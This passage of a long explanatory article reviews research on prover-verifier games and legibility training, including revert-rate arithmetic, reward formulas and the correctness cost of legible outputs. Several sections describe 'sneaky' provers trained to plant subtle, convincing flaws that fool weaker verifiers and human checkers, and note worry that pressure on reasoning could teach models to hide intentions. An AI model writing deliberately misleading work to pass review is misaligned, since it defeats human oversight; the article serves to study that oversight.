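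A merge rate says little about faults because more lenient reviewers also merge more. A revert happens only after a wrong change gets past review, someone notices the fault, and that person decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. Let $w$ be the share of submitted changes that are wrong, $f$ the share of those that reviewers approve, $d$ the chance that someone later notices the fault, and $u$ the chance that they respond with a revert. Ignoring reverts for other reasons, the number of reverts per submitted change is

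$$R = w \times f \times d \times u$$

The invented figures below give the same result in four different situations.

| Situation | $w$ | $f$ | $d$ | $u$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI tools | 20% | 25% | 40% | 50% | 1% |
| Fewer wrong changes, weaker review | 10% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 1% |
| Weaker review, fewer faults noticed | 20% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 1% |
| Weaker review, more repairs instead of reverts | 20% | 50% | 40% | 25% | 1% |

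In the last three rows, the false positive rate $f$ doubles but the revert rate stays the same. All three cases are plausible. Better models may write fewer wrong changes. If fewer people read the code, faults may stay hidden for longer, and those in the newest changes have had little time to surface. AI tools also make repairs easier, so developers may fix a fault in place rather than revert the change. But a flat revert rate is equally compatible with no change in any of the four quantities, so it isn't evidence that reviewers are missing more.

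Bug fixes are slightly more informative. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the estimated number of bug-fix pull requests per developer was 2.6 times what it had been earlier, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired new faults or cleared old ones. In the 7 and 14 days after merging AI-labelled work, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. But the researchers didn't know which files each change touched, so they couldn't match fixes to the code that needed them.

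They also found that AI-labelled pull requests were less likely than others to be reverts. This shows what developers used AI to write, but not how often AI-written changes were later reverted. Measuring that would require linking each revert to the pull request it reversed.

The total number of faults can also rise when the rate does not. If reviewers wrongly approve 5% of submitted changes, a company that handles 1,000 changes a month merges 50 faulty ones. At 3.1 times the volume and the same rate, it merges 155.

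The company could measure missed faults directly by drawing a random sample of pull requests from each period, including rejected ones, and giving experienced engineers enough time to find out which were wrong. Comparing their findings with the original decisions would give an estimate of $f$. The estimate wouldn't show whether training had made the code more misleading, because the company's models, tools and review rules also changed between the two periods.

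To answer that question, reviewers would have to judge code from one model before and after training, without knowing which version wrote it. None of these studies of later models did this, so the 2024 experiment is still the more direct evidence of how training affects human review, although it used only ten reviewers and a small model.

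## Prover-verifier training step by step

Prover-verifier training is the main method researchers have proposed for using the training reward to keep mistakes easy to catch. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and its reward depends partly on whether a much smaller model, the verifier, accepts them. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea with small neural networks and toy problems. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues applied it to language models from the GPT-4 family. Their experiments used only grade-school mathematics, with code just as an illustration, so none of the results in this section concern programs.

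### Training for correct answers alone

In a typical problem, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The model has to find the father's age, which is 45. It writes out its working and then gives the answer.

As a baseline, Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover with PPO, the algorithm used in the 2024 code experiment, and rewarded it only for getting the final answer right. The prover became much better at the problems. But its solutions grew longer because it came to work through each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. After about 8,000 training steps, accuracy fell sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length.

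The researchers then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. The contractors could not use calculators, scratch paper or chatbots, and were not told whether their verdicts were right. Each saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each version of the model, so guessing would have been right half the time. After dropping four contractors who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements, more than 200 per person and a far larger sample than the code experiment got from its ten reviewers.

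The contractors were slower and less accurate on the trained prover's solutions than on the original prover's. They made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The paper shows human accuracy only in charts. The main chart's axis runs from 65% to 85%, so its error rates lie between 15% and 35%. For errors to nearly double within that range, accuracy must have fallen from a little over 80% to roughly 70%.

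Some of those errors may have been harmless. The researchers count a solution as correct if its final answer is right, but they told contractors to judge whether the whole solution was valid. A contractor who rejected an unintelligible solution with the right final answer would have been marked wrong. The researchers report overall accuracy, not a false positive rate, so it's unclear how many of the extra errors were wrong solutions that people approved.

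The choice of problems may also have contributed to the drop in human accuracy. Only problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed could supply both a correct and a wrong solution. As a model improves, the problems it still fails are probably harder, and people may find their solutions more difficult to judge, whatever the style. Accuracy did fall most on problems that the model could not reliably solve.

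The loss of legibility fits the neglect explanation. But working through a problem in several ways may also have helped the model get the right answer. If so, the reward actively favoured long solutions, which would be a competing pressure.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about more recent training methods. Rewarding right answers was not enough to make a model's written reasoning verifiable, which the paper defines as explicit and reliable enough to lead an outside verifier to the same answer. The paper did not repeat the experiment with contractors.

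### A game between a prover and a verifier

Anil and colleagues started from interactive proofs, an idea from the theory of computation. A powerful but untrusted prover sends a message about a yes-or-no question to a weaker but trusted verifier. The verifier scores by answering correctly, while the prover scores whenever the verifier answers yes, even if the correct answer is no. Their interests therefore conflict only when the correct answer is no.

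In this setting, a checking procedure is complete if some prover can always convince the verifier that the answer is yes when it is yes. The procedure is sound if no prover can ever convince the verifier that the answer is yes when it is no.

One of their experiments used a ten-by-ten grid of red and blue squares. The verifier had to decide whether the grid contained a plus sign of a particular colour, but it could process only part of the grid and depended on the prover to choose which part. During training, the two models learned a procedure that nobody had programmed. The prover sent the coordinates of the plus if there was one. If there wasn't, it sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier examined that patch and answered no.

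The conflict of interests between prover and verifier was essential. The researchers also trained verifiers alongside provers that always helped. They then froze both kinds of verifier and trained the provers further to win acceptance whether or not the claim was true. They also tried optimising the messages directly. The verifiers trained only with helpful provers had never received a misleading message, so they had not learned to check messages, and they accepted every false claim. Those trained in the game rejected all or nearly all of them.

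The result also depends on the order in which the two players fix their strategies. Anil and colleagues analyzed eight possible orders, which fall into four groups.

| Who fixes a strategy first | When the problem appears | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | After the verifier's choice | Every equilibrium is complete and sound |
| Both at once | After both choices | A complete and sound equilibrium exists, but so do useless ones |
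| Prover | After both choices | The prover sends messages that carry no information |
| Any order | Before the verifier's choice | The verifier answers that one problem and checks nothing |

If the prover goes first, the verifier can adapt to anything informative in its messages, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. If both choose at once, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores all messages, because neither can start a useful procedure alone. If the verifier goes first, the prover can look for any loophole in its checking rule, so the verifier can do well only if the rule has none.

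### What the theorem guarantees

In Kirchner and colleagues' version, the verifier receives a problem with a full written solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. A single prover plays two roles. In both, its task is to write solutions that the verifier accepts, but the solutions should be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role.

The definition of checkability given earlier adapts the two properties to this game. Its completeness condition requires the helpful prover to solve every problem and the verifier to accept each of those solutions.

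In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) object that this kind of completeness mixes up solving problems with convincing the verifier. A model that solves 60% of its problems, and explains those solutions so well that the verifier accepts them all, would fail the definition because of the other 40%. They propose requiring only that the verifier accept the correct solutions. This is closer to what a reviewer needs, since a reviewer can handle a model that is sometimes wrong as long as its mistakes are visible.

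The theorem of Kirchner and colleagues concerns a game in which the verifier fixes its strategy first and does best when its scores match correctness exactly. The prover's reward must follow two rules:

- A solution that fits the prover's role always earns more than one that doesn't.
- Among solutions that fit the role, a higher verifier score earns more.

Under these conditions, the players are in equilibrium, with nothing to gain by changing strategy, exactly when completeness and soundness hold.

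If the verifier would accept some wrong solution, the sneaky prover could get a higher reward by switching to it, and the verifier would then be making a mistake that a better rule would avoid. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could get a higher reward by switching to a correct solution. At least one player can therefore still improve unless the verifier rejects every wrong solution and the helpful prover solves every problem correctly.

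Real models do not meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem allows the prover to be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem, whereas a language model generates text partly at random and may be unable to write a correct solution. Training neural networks is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The researchers therefore aimed for an approximation and tested soundness with a limited set of attacks.

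The proof also assumes that an error-free verifier is available. A verifier that could solve every problem alone would qualify, because it could ignore the working and compare the final answers. Completeness and soundness could then hold even if the solutions were gibberish, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee legibility. The method has to rely on the verifier being too weak to judge answers without the working, and on people needing the same kind of help as the verifier.

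People are also less reliable than the verifiers in such theorems. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a human reviewer may misjudge a check even when someone has spelled it out.

### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues combined a standard set of grade-school math problems with 100,000 more that ChatGPT had generated. They split the problems in half so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same one. Both models had already had some light training on mathematical text, including derivations written by people. In the main run, the verifier's pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, had used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

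Each round starts with the verifier. The researchers collect solutions from the original prover and, after the first round, from the provers of earlier rounds too. They balance each prover's contribution so that half of its solutions are correct. The verifier then learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one wrong. If its scores for two solutions are $V_1$ and $V_2$, the implied probability that solution 1 is the correct one is

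$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_1 - V_2)}}$$

If the correct solution scores 2 and the wrong one scores 1, this probability is about 0.73. Training pushes the scores apart, and at a gap of 3 the probability is about 0.95. The formula depends only on the gap, so the researchers add a small penalty to keep the scores centred near zero.

The prover is trained next. A single model plays both roles, depending on its instructions. In the sneaky role, it is told to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, not to point the flaw out, and to expect negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. PPO then trains the model to earn more reward in both roles, with a small penalty for drifting away from the original prover.

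In the main run, this phase ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. At that point the sneaky prover had found a weakness in the verifier. The researchers added its solutions to the next verifier's training data, so the same trick was less likely to work again.

Both models then restarted from their original state. Only the collection of solutions carried over, and the number of solutions per problem stayed constant. A verifier from a late round had therefore trained for no longer than an early one, but had seen a wider range of mistakes.

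### The reward formula

The researchers tried three rewards and preferred one that they call signed relative convincingness. The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role. The training system subtracts the batch's average verifier score from each score to get a centred score $V'_i$, and then sets the reward:

$$R_i = \begin{cases} a_i V'_i & \text{if } V'_i > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

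Here $a_i$ is +1 if the solution fits the role and −1 if it doesn't. A correct solution fits the helpful role, and a wrong one fits the sneaky role.

Suppose a helpful batch has verifier scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The average is 0.5, so the centred scores are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If the first solution is correct and the second is wrong, the first gets a reward of 1.5 and the second gets −0.5. The other two get −1 each, whether or not they are correct. The last column of the table shows the rewards the same solutions would get in the sneaky role.

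| Solution | Verifier score | Centred score | Correct? | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 | Yes | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | No | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | −0.5 | Either | −1 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −1.5 | Either | −1 | −1 |

PPO makes a solution more likely if it earns more reward than expected. If the expected reward is close to the helpful batch's average of −0.25, training makes A more likely, B slightly less likely, and C and D much less likely. C becomes less likely even if it is correct, so the prover learns to avoid correct solutions that the verifier scores low.

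This breaks the theorem's first rule, because a wrong solution such as B can get a higher reward than a correct one such as C. Kirchner and colleagues chose the flat penalty to prioritise convincing the verifier over fitting the role. The helpful prover loses more than 1 for a wrong solution only if that solution's centred score is above 1.

The second reward follows the rule more closely. A solution earns its verifier score if it fits the role and −2 if it doesn't, so in the helpful batch A would earn 2, B would earn −2, and C would earn 0 if correct. But training went worse with this reward. The sneaky prover quickly learned to write wrong solutions but was slow to make them convincing, and the number of steps it needed to beat the verifier did not rise steadily from round to round.

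The researchers suspect that the two roles settled into different styles. Since helpful solutions are mostly correct and sneaky ones mostly wrong, a verifier could predict correctness from style without learning to find errors. They tested this with a very small classifier that guessed which role had written a solution. Under the preferred reward, the classifier became almost perfectly accurate during the first round but was close to chance throughout the last round. Under the second reward, it could tell the roles apart throughout training. Anil and colleagues had warned about such giveaways, which they call a prover's "tell", and froze their verifiers during testing partly to rule them out.

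### Did the verifier become harder to fool?

In the main run, the sneaky prover needed more steps in each round to match the helpful prover's scores. This could have happened because the two roles share weights and interfere with each other, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate provers that were only sneaky. They attacked each verifier with three of these provers, one for each reward they had tried.

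Verifiers from later rounds generally took longer to fool. When verifiers had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps on any verifier after the initial round. When they had a thousandth, they remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. A longer or different attack might still succeed, and the researchers acknowledge that their set of attacks is far from complete.

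The verifiers also had to pick the best solution from sets in which exactly half were correct. Verifiers from later rounds chose a correct solution more often, but each judged solutions from the helpful prover of its own round, so the improvement could come from a better verifier, clearer solutions or both.

### Helpful solutions and human accuracy

The helpful prover solved more problems in later rounds, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the last round, they were as accurate as they had been on the original prover's solutions. Their accuracy was a little over 80%, compared with roughly 70% for the prover trained only for correct answers, though these figures are estimates from the chart's axis. OpenAI says the helpful prover gained only half as much in correctness as that prover did.

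In the example about Shawna's father, the original prover gave little more than two calculations. By round 5, the prover wrote whose age it was calculating, did one multiplication, and moved on to the next person. The later solution is longer, but each step uses a single fact from the problem, so someone in a hurry can check it line by line.

The choice of problems is unlikely to explain why the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as the rounds went on. The prover also got better, so the problems it still sometimes failed should have become harder.

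Less training could also explain part of the helpful prover's difference from the baseline, because a prover trained for fewer steps would stay closer to the human-like style it started with. But it doesn't explain the improvement between rounds. Each round began again from the original model, and later rounds tended to run longer because the sneaky prover took more steps to catch up, yet solutions from later rounds were easier to judge.

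Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that what helped a small model also helped people, since the reward used no human judgement. Their evidence is fairly strong for the problems they used, but all the helpful solutions in the main study came from one sequence of training rounds. The code experiment has the same limitation.

### Sneaky solutions

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. In OpenAI's published examples, the sneaky solution from round 1 gets Shawna's age right but then gives 5 times 9 as 36, which anyone who knows the multiplication table can see is wrong. In round 3, the prover multiplies Aliya's age by 5 to get 15 for Shawna's, then multiplies by 5 again to get 75 for the father's. The arithmetic is all correct, so a reader has to compare the working with the problem to find the mistake.

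To measure the change, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of each solution. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. In later rounds, most of a sneaky solution was sound and the flaw was confined to one place.

Kim and Lee give an example in which the flaw is an omission. A question says that a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and asks for the total. A sneaky model from late in their own version of the training correctly calculates 126 books for today, then gives 126 as the answer without adding yesterday's 42. This is much like the fault in `longest_run`, since each line of working is true but one is missing.

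In the study by Kirchner and colleagues, people judged sneaky solutions less accurately as the rounds went on. The abstract presents this finding alongside the results for helpful solutions, but it comes from an earlier pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. Only ten contractors took part. They had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. If they grew tired or careless, their accuracy would have dropped even if the solutions were equally hard to judge in every round. If they improved with practice, the true drop would be larger than the measured one. The main study randomised who judged which solutions, but it did not include sneaky ones.

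The GPT-4 ratings and the published examples make it plausible that later sneaky solutions were harder for people to catch. The training also produces a model that is good at writing convincing mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using this model to train others to criticise solutions.

### Why the verifier's size matters

The training behaved similarly with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. It failed at both extremes.

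When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the compute, training became unstable and the prover wrote nonsense. In one solution to the problem about Shawna's father, the prover wrote repeatedly that it would introduce useful concepts and notations, stated that 3 times 5 is 190, and concluded that someone paid 385 dollars. A verifier this weak may be unable to follow even a clear argument. It would then judge solutions only by superficial features, such as phrases that often appear in correct solutions, and the prover would get more reward for including these features than for explaining its steps.

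When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved many problems but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier became no more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily imitate the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself. Another reason, which follows from the gap in the theorem, is that a verifier that can solve a problem needs only the final answer, so it puts little pressure on the prover to explain anything. The reward then works much like the one in the correctness-only baseline, which also produced accurate but hard-to-read solutions.

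These explanations are reasonable but untested. The researchers tuned the mix of old and new solutions for the verifier that had a thousandth of the prover's compute, then reused that mix for the other sizes. The largest and smallest verifiers may have failed partly because it didn't suit them. The human judgements for the equal-sized verifier also come from the flawed pilot. The useful range may well differ for other models or harder problems.

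### Rewarding only what convinces the verifier

The third reward was the verifier's score alone, and the prover was not assigned roles. In the worked batch, the four solutions would receive rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1 whether they were right or wrong. This is close to ordinary RLHF, except that the researchers retrained the verifier after each round on the incorrect solutions it had scored highly.

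Each round continued until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. This generally took longer in later rounds, so the verifier became more robust to this kind of training. But contractors' accuracy at judging solutions didn't change significantly across three successive rounds.

One likely reason is that this reward breaks the rule that a solution fitting the role must earn more. A correct solution earns no more than an equally convincing wrong one, so the prover has no incentive to write so that the two can be told apart. The contractors also judged solutions from the end of each round, when the prover had learned to exploit the verifier and was wrong most of the time. With separate roles, the helpful prover still has a reason to be correct while the sneaky prover searches for weaknesses.

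However, the contractors' judgements again come from the ten-person pilot, which could easily have missed a modest gain. Kirchner and colleagues say only that they lack evidence of an improvement for human readers.

### A reproduction with open models

Kim and Lee appear to have published the only direct reproduction so far, as a baseline for their own method. They used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters as the prover and Qwen2 with 1.5 billion as the verifier, again on grade-school math problems.

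Some of the original behaviour returned. The verifier became harder to fool, and in round 4 the sneaky prover failed to match the helpful prover's scores even after eight passes through the data. The helpful prover's accuracy also began to fall partway through each round shown, as Kirchner and colleagues had reported. It ended at 22.3%, far below the 57.0% of a model trained only for correct answers.

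The set-up differed from the original in ways that could affect these results. Kim and Lee gave the sneaky prover the right answer so that it could avoid it, which made training faster. They also rescaled the verifier's scores, used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, and trained the verifier on single solutions instead of pairs. Their verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover. The gap in ability was probably much narrower than in the original, where the two models differed a thousandfold in compute.

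Kim and Lee did not ask people to judge any solutions. Their reproduction therefore supports the account of how the two models behave during training, but the evidence that people also benefit still comes from the 2024 study.

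## What legibility training costs in correctness

Prover-verifier training kept solutions easy to check, but the resulting prover solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers, a loss called the legibility tax. Nearly all measurements of this tax come from school mathematics and logic puzzles. The only one here that uses a coding benchmark concerns the readability of the model's reasoning, not its code.

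The name "legibility tax" goes back to Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). The post doesn't use the phrase, but Kirchner and colleagues cite it when they introduce the term. An alignment tax is anything extra spent or given up to make an AI system behave as people intend. Leike, who later co-wrote the prover-verifier study, distinguishes between lost performance, added development effort, and delays before release.

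Leike also suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computation a model needs to regain its old score. If it must always write two attempts and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. This measure can reveal a loss that doesn't show up when comparing accuracy alone.

### Checking the size of the tax

Kim and Lee report that the legible prover in Kirchner and colleagues' original study solved 60% of problems, compared with 80% for a prover trained on correctness alone. The study gives its accuracy figures in charts and doesn't state these numbers in the text. OpenAI says the legible prover achieved half the gain of correctness-only training. The two accounts agree if the prover solved about 40% of problems before training, since the gains would then be 20 and 40 points. A loss of around 20 points is therefore plausible, but it hasn't been measured precisely.

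A tax of that size doubles the number of wrong solutions, which can cancel out the benefit to reviewers. Suppose reviewers misjudge 17% of the legible prover's solutions and 30% of the other prover's, roughly in line with the contractors' results, and misjudge correct and wrong solutions equally often. The last column shows what would happen if legibility training didn't reduce correctness.

| Per 100 problems | Legible prover | Correctness-only prover | Legible, with no tax |
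|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Correct and approved | 50 | 56 | 66 |
| Wrong and approved | 7 | 6 | 3 |

In this example, slightly more wrong solutions get past reviewers with the legible prover, even though its false positive rate is much lower. The actual false positive rates are unknown, and the contractors judged only problems that the model sometimes got wrong, so in practice legibility training could either increase or decrease the number of wrong solutions that get through. But if training doubles the number of wrong solutions, the false positive rate has to fall by more than half for fewer of them to get through.

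The size of the legibility tax also depends on when the baseline stops training. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped their correctness-only prover earlier, when it was less accurate but easier to read. They know of no principled way to choose that point. A fairer comparison would match the two provers on how well people can judge their solutions, and it might show a smaller gap in accuracy.

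Extra attempts might also recover some of the loss. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of being correct and the verifier always picked a correct one when there was one, two attempts would solve 84% of problems. That would remove the 20-point loss but take about twice the compute. Real attempts aren't independent, though. For around a third of the problems in each round, the prover's 128 sampled solutions were either all correct or all wrong, so more attempts at those would change little.

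### Possible causes

Part of the loss in correctness may come from a conflict between being correct and being convincing. The preferred reward penalised even correct solutions if the verifier scored them low, so training would favour a simpler, less reliable method over one that solved more problems but that the small verifier couldn't follow.

Another possible cause is the sneaky role, which shared the helpful prover's weights. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the shared weights may be why. The model also spent only about half its attempts in the helpful role, so it got less practice at solving problems than the baseline did in the same number of attempts. Researchers could test this explanation by training a prover with only the helpful role against the verifiers from the original rounds.

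The model also had to work out its solution in the same text that it had to make legible. A language model can use its earlier text as scratch paper, as the prover trained only for correctness did at length, but someone checking the solution would prefer a single short argument. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that training the reasoning itself may have limited accuracy, and that their estimate of the trade-off "may be overly pessimistic". They propose letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to explain the solution. They also worry that pressure on the reasoning could teach a model to hide its intentions.

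Restricting the form of a model's output can reduce its accuracy even without further training. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that asking open-weight models for structured output, such as JSON or LaTeX, substantially reduced their performance in reasoning and writing. Most of the loss in accuracy came from the instruction itself rather than from software that forced the output into the right format. Telling GPT-5.5 to avoid wasteful code, as Orlanski and colleagues did, may have had a similar effect, since the model then passed all the tests at fewer stages. Neither result measures legibility training, but both make it plausible that requiring a model to write in a particular way reduces its accuracy.

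### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee put the two-model idea into practice in February 2026, in what they call a decoupled prover-verifier game. They used grade-school mathematics problems, with 8,000 for the solver and translators and another 8,000 for the verifier. The method works as follows:

1. They train a solver, based on Llama 2, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They then freeze it and collect 16 solutions to each problem.
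2. A faithful translator receives a problem and one of the solver's solutions. It rewrites the solution in clear steps and must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong.
3. A sneaky translator also receives the correct answer. It must write a convincing solution that ends in a different answer.
4. A verifier, based on Qwen2, learns to judge whether a rewritten solution has the correct answer. It sees the problem and the rewrite, but not the solver's original working.
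5. The translators train to convince this verifier, and further rounds follow as in the ordinary game.

One model again plays both the faithful and the sneaky role, but interference between the roles now does little harm to correctness because the frozen solver supplies the answers.

Kim and Lee prove that this game is in equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator keeps every answer, and the verifier accepts the translator's correct rewrites and rejects every wrong solution. The model no longer has to solve every problem, but the proof still assumes an error-free verifier, so like the earlier theorem, it doesn't guarantee legibility.

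### The faithful translator's reward

For each of the solver's solutions, the faithful translator writes four versions. The training system converts their verifier scores to a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If $v'$ is a version's score on this scale, its reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if it changes the solver's answer or } v' \le 0 \\ v' & \text{if it keeps the answer, } v' > 0 \text{ and the solver is right} \\ -v' & \text{if it keeps the answer, } v' > 0 \text{ and the solver is wrong} \end{cases}$$

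The minus sign in the last line penalises the translator for making a wrong answer convincing. Without it, the translator would get the same reward for making the solver's wrong answers convincing as for making its correct ones convincing. The translator isn't told whether the solver is right, so a trick that makes every rewrite more convincing gains reward on correct solutions but loses it on wrong ones. A style that makes only correct solutions more convincing avoids that loss.

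With the researchers' settings, though, reversing the sign has a weaker effect than it seems to. Suppose four versions all keep the solver's answer and have verifier scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 before rescaling. The training algorithm compares each version's reward with the average of the other three and makes the version more likely if its reward is higher.

| Version | $v'$ | Reward if solver is right | Reward if solver is wrong | Difference if solver is wrong |
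|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 | +0.14 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 | +1.33 |
| C | −0.45 | −2 | −2 | −0.74 |
| D | −1.34 | −2 | −2 | −0.74 |

When the solver is wrong, the least convincing versions, C and D, still get the lowest reward. Even the most convincing version becomes slightly more likely, and B gains the most. This isn't specific to the example, because none of four scores can be more than about 1.73 standard deviations above their average, so the penalty for a convincing wrong answer never reaches 2. The reward thus discourages extremely convincing defences of wrong answers but is still higher for fairly convincing ones than for unconvincing ones. Dropping the flat penalty for low scores when the solver is wrong would fix this.

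### Whether the tax disappears

Kim and Lee tested the systems on 1,024 new problems.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator's answer matched the solver's on all but about two problems (99.8%), so by this measure translation loses almost no correctness. But the translator is given the solver's final answer and told to end with it, so the result mainly shows that it can copy a number. It doesn't measure whether the translator's explanations help anyone check the answer.

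No human reviewers judged the translators' output. Kim and Lee say that the faithful translator's output generally became shorter and more structured, but in their sample for the library problem, training also removed the one step that would have distinguished the correct solution from the wrong one. Before training, the faithful translator wrote out the addition. After eight rounds, it gives 42 books for yesterday and 126 for today, then states the answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator leaves out the same step and answers 126.

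That is only one sample, and most readers can add 42 to 126, but it shows why brevity is a poor substitute for a test with reviewers. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses length as one measure of legibility and adds a second, in which a weaker model has to continue a partial solution. The library solution was shorter, but a reader who needed the missing step would still be worse off.

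The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven. The decoupled system could write up to 2,048 tokens of working and then up to 2,048 more of explanation, while the ordinary prover had to solve the problem in the text it showed the verifier. Kim and Lee concede that this lack of prior reasoning may be another main cause of the ordinary game's low accuracy. A useful control would let the ordinary prover write private working first and show the verifier only its final explanation. If its accuracy rose to about 57%, then combining working and explanation in one text would account for most of the lost accuracy. If it stayed near 22%, conflicting rewards or shared weights would be more likely causes.

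The reproduction of the ordinary game also did worse than the original. It achieved only about 27% of the gain from correctness-only training, while OpenAI reported about half. Much of the nearly 35-point gap that the translator closed may therefore come from a weak reproduction.

The decoupled system writes two texts for each problem, which takes extra computation that the accuracy figures don't measure. If the texts are equally long and the models are the same size, the system uses roughly twice the computation of the solver alone. On Leike's measure, that is a tax of about 100%, or less if the explanation is shorter. The extra computation would be worthwhile for many uses.

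It is also unclear whether the method would work with stronger models. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and even after training, the solver got 43% of these school problems wrong. In a preliminary experiment with a smaller verifier, with half a billion parameters, Kim and Lee saw only limited improvement in legibility. This is worrying because legibility matters most when the checker is much weaker than the solver.

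Finally, a legible rewrite does not necessarily show how the solver reached its answer. The translator is told to keep the solver's reasoning, but its reward depends only on the answer. If the solver guessed correctly, the translator can supply a valid argument that played no part in the guess. That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right. The danger is with wrong answers, because a clean rewrite may leave out an obvious mistake in the solver's untidy working. Showing reviewers both texts would reduce this risk but give them more to read.

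### Other measurements of the trade-off

Training on a different measure of clear reasoning reduces correctness less. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, cut off a model's reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and had three other models continue from each point. The first model earned a point each time one of the others reached the same answer it had, correct or not.

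They compared this reward with one for correctness alone and with a single reward combining both goals. Their own method, REMUL, first trains the model to be easy to follow, then separately trains it on correct final answers without directly training the reasoning again. The table shows their average accuracy over four sets of logic and reasoning problems, giving each set equal weight.

| Training | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
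|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 51.5% |
| Correctness only | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Easy-to-follow reasoning only | 48.1% | 49.3% |
| Both goals in one reward | 49.8% | 50.6% |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 53.0% |

Compared with training for correctness alone, the combined reward lowered accuracy by about four points and left both models less accurate than before any training. With separate training for the two goals, the loss was between one and two points. The training had no sneaky role, so this is the best evidence that conflicting rewards can reduce accuracy by themselves. The remaining gap is too small to be sure of, since three of the four sets had 250 questions or fewer. The other models were also about as large as the one they followed, so the figures don't show how much accuracy a model would lose by writing for a much weaker reader.

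*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* found that models trained with two added rewards for their reasoning were as accurate as models rewarded only for correct answers. One reward was for reasoning that let a strong outside model reach the same answer with or without seeing the question. The other was for reasoning that affected the model's own answer. The models were small, and the main results came from one with 3 billion parameters.

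Making the reasoning clearer did not reduce correctness, possibly because the model did not need that reasoning to answer. On tasks where the reasoning ended up both unclear and unimportant to the answer, the model learned about as well when it answered without reasoning. Clarity is more likely to reduce correctness on problems where the model needs its written reasoning, and those are often the ones where a reviewer most needs help.

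The coding result comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a model that tended to mix languages in its reasoning. In a test on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers added a reward for staying in one language, which made the output more readable. Performance stayed about the same on mathematics but fell slightly on a coding benchmark. The reward applied to the language of the model's output, and the test didn't measure whether the programs became easier to review.

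## Applying legibility training to code

In school mathematics, a checker can separate the final answer from the explanation. Kim and Lee only had to compare two numbers to see whether their translator had kept the solver's answer, however much it had changed the working. A program has no short, separate answer to compare. Reviewers read the same text the computer runs, so a change that makes the code clearer may also change what it does.

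A model could leave the program unchanged and write a separate explanation, but the reviewer would then have to check that the explanation matches the code, and a false explanation can be as easy to read as a true one.

### Labels that come from tests

Prover-verifier training requires labels for which solutions are correct. In mathematics these come from the known final answer, but for programs they usually come from tests, which can pass incorrect programs or fail correct ones.

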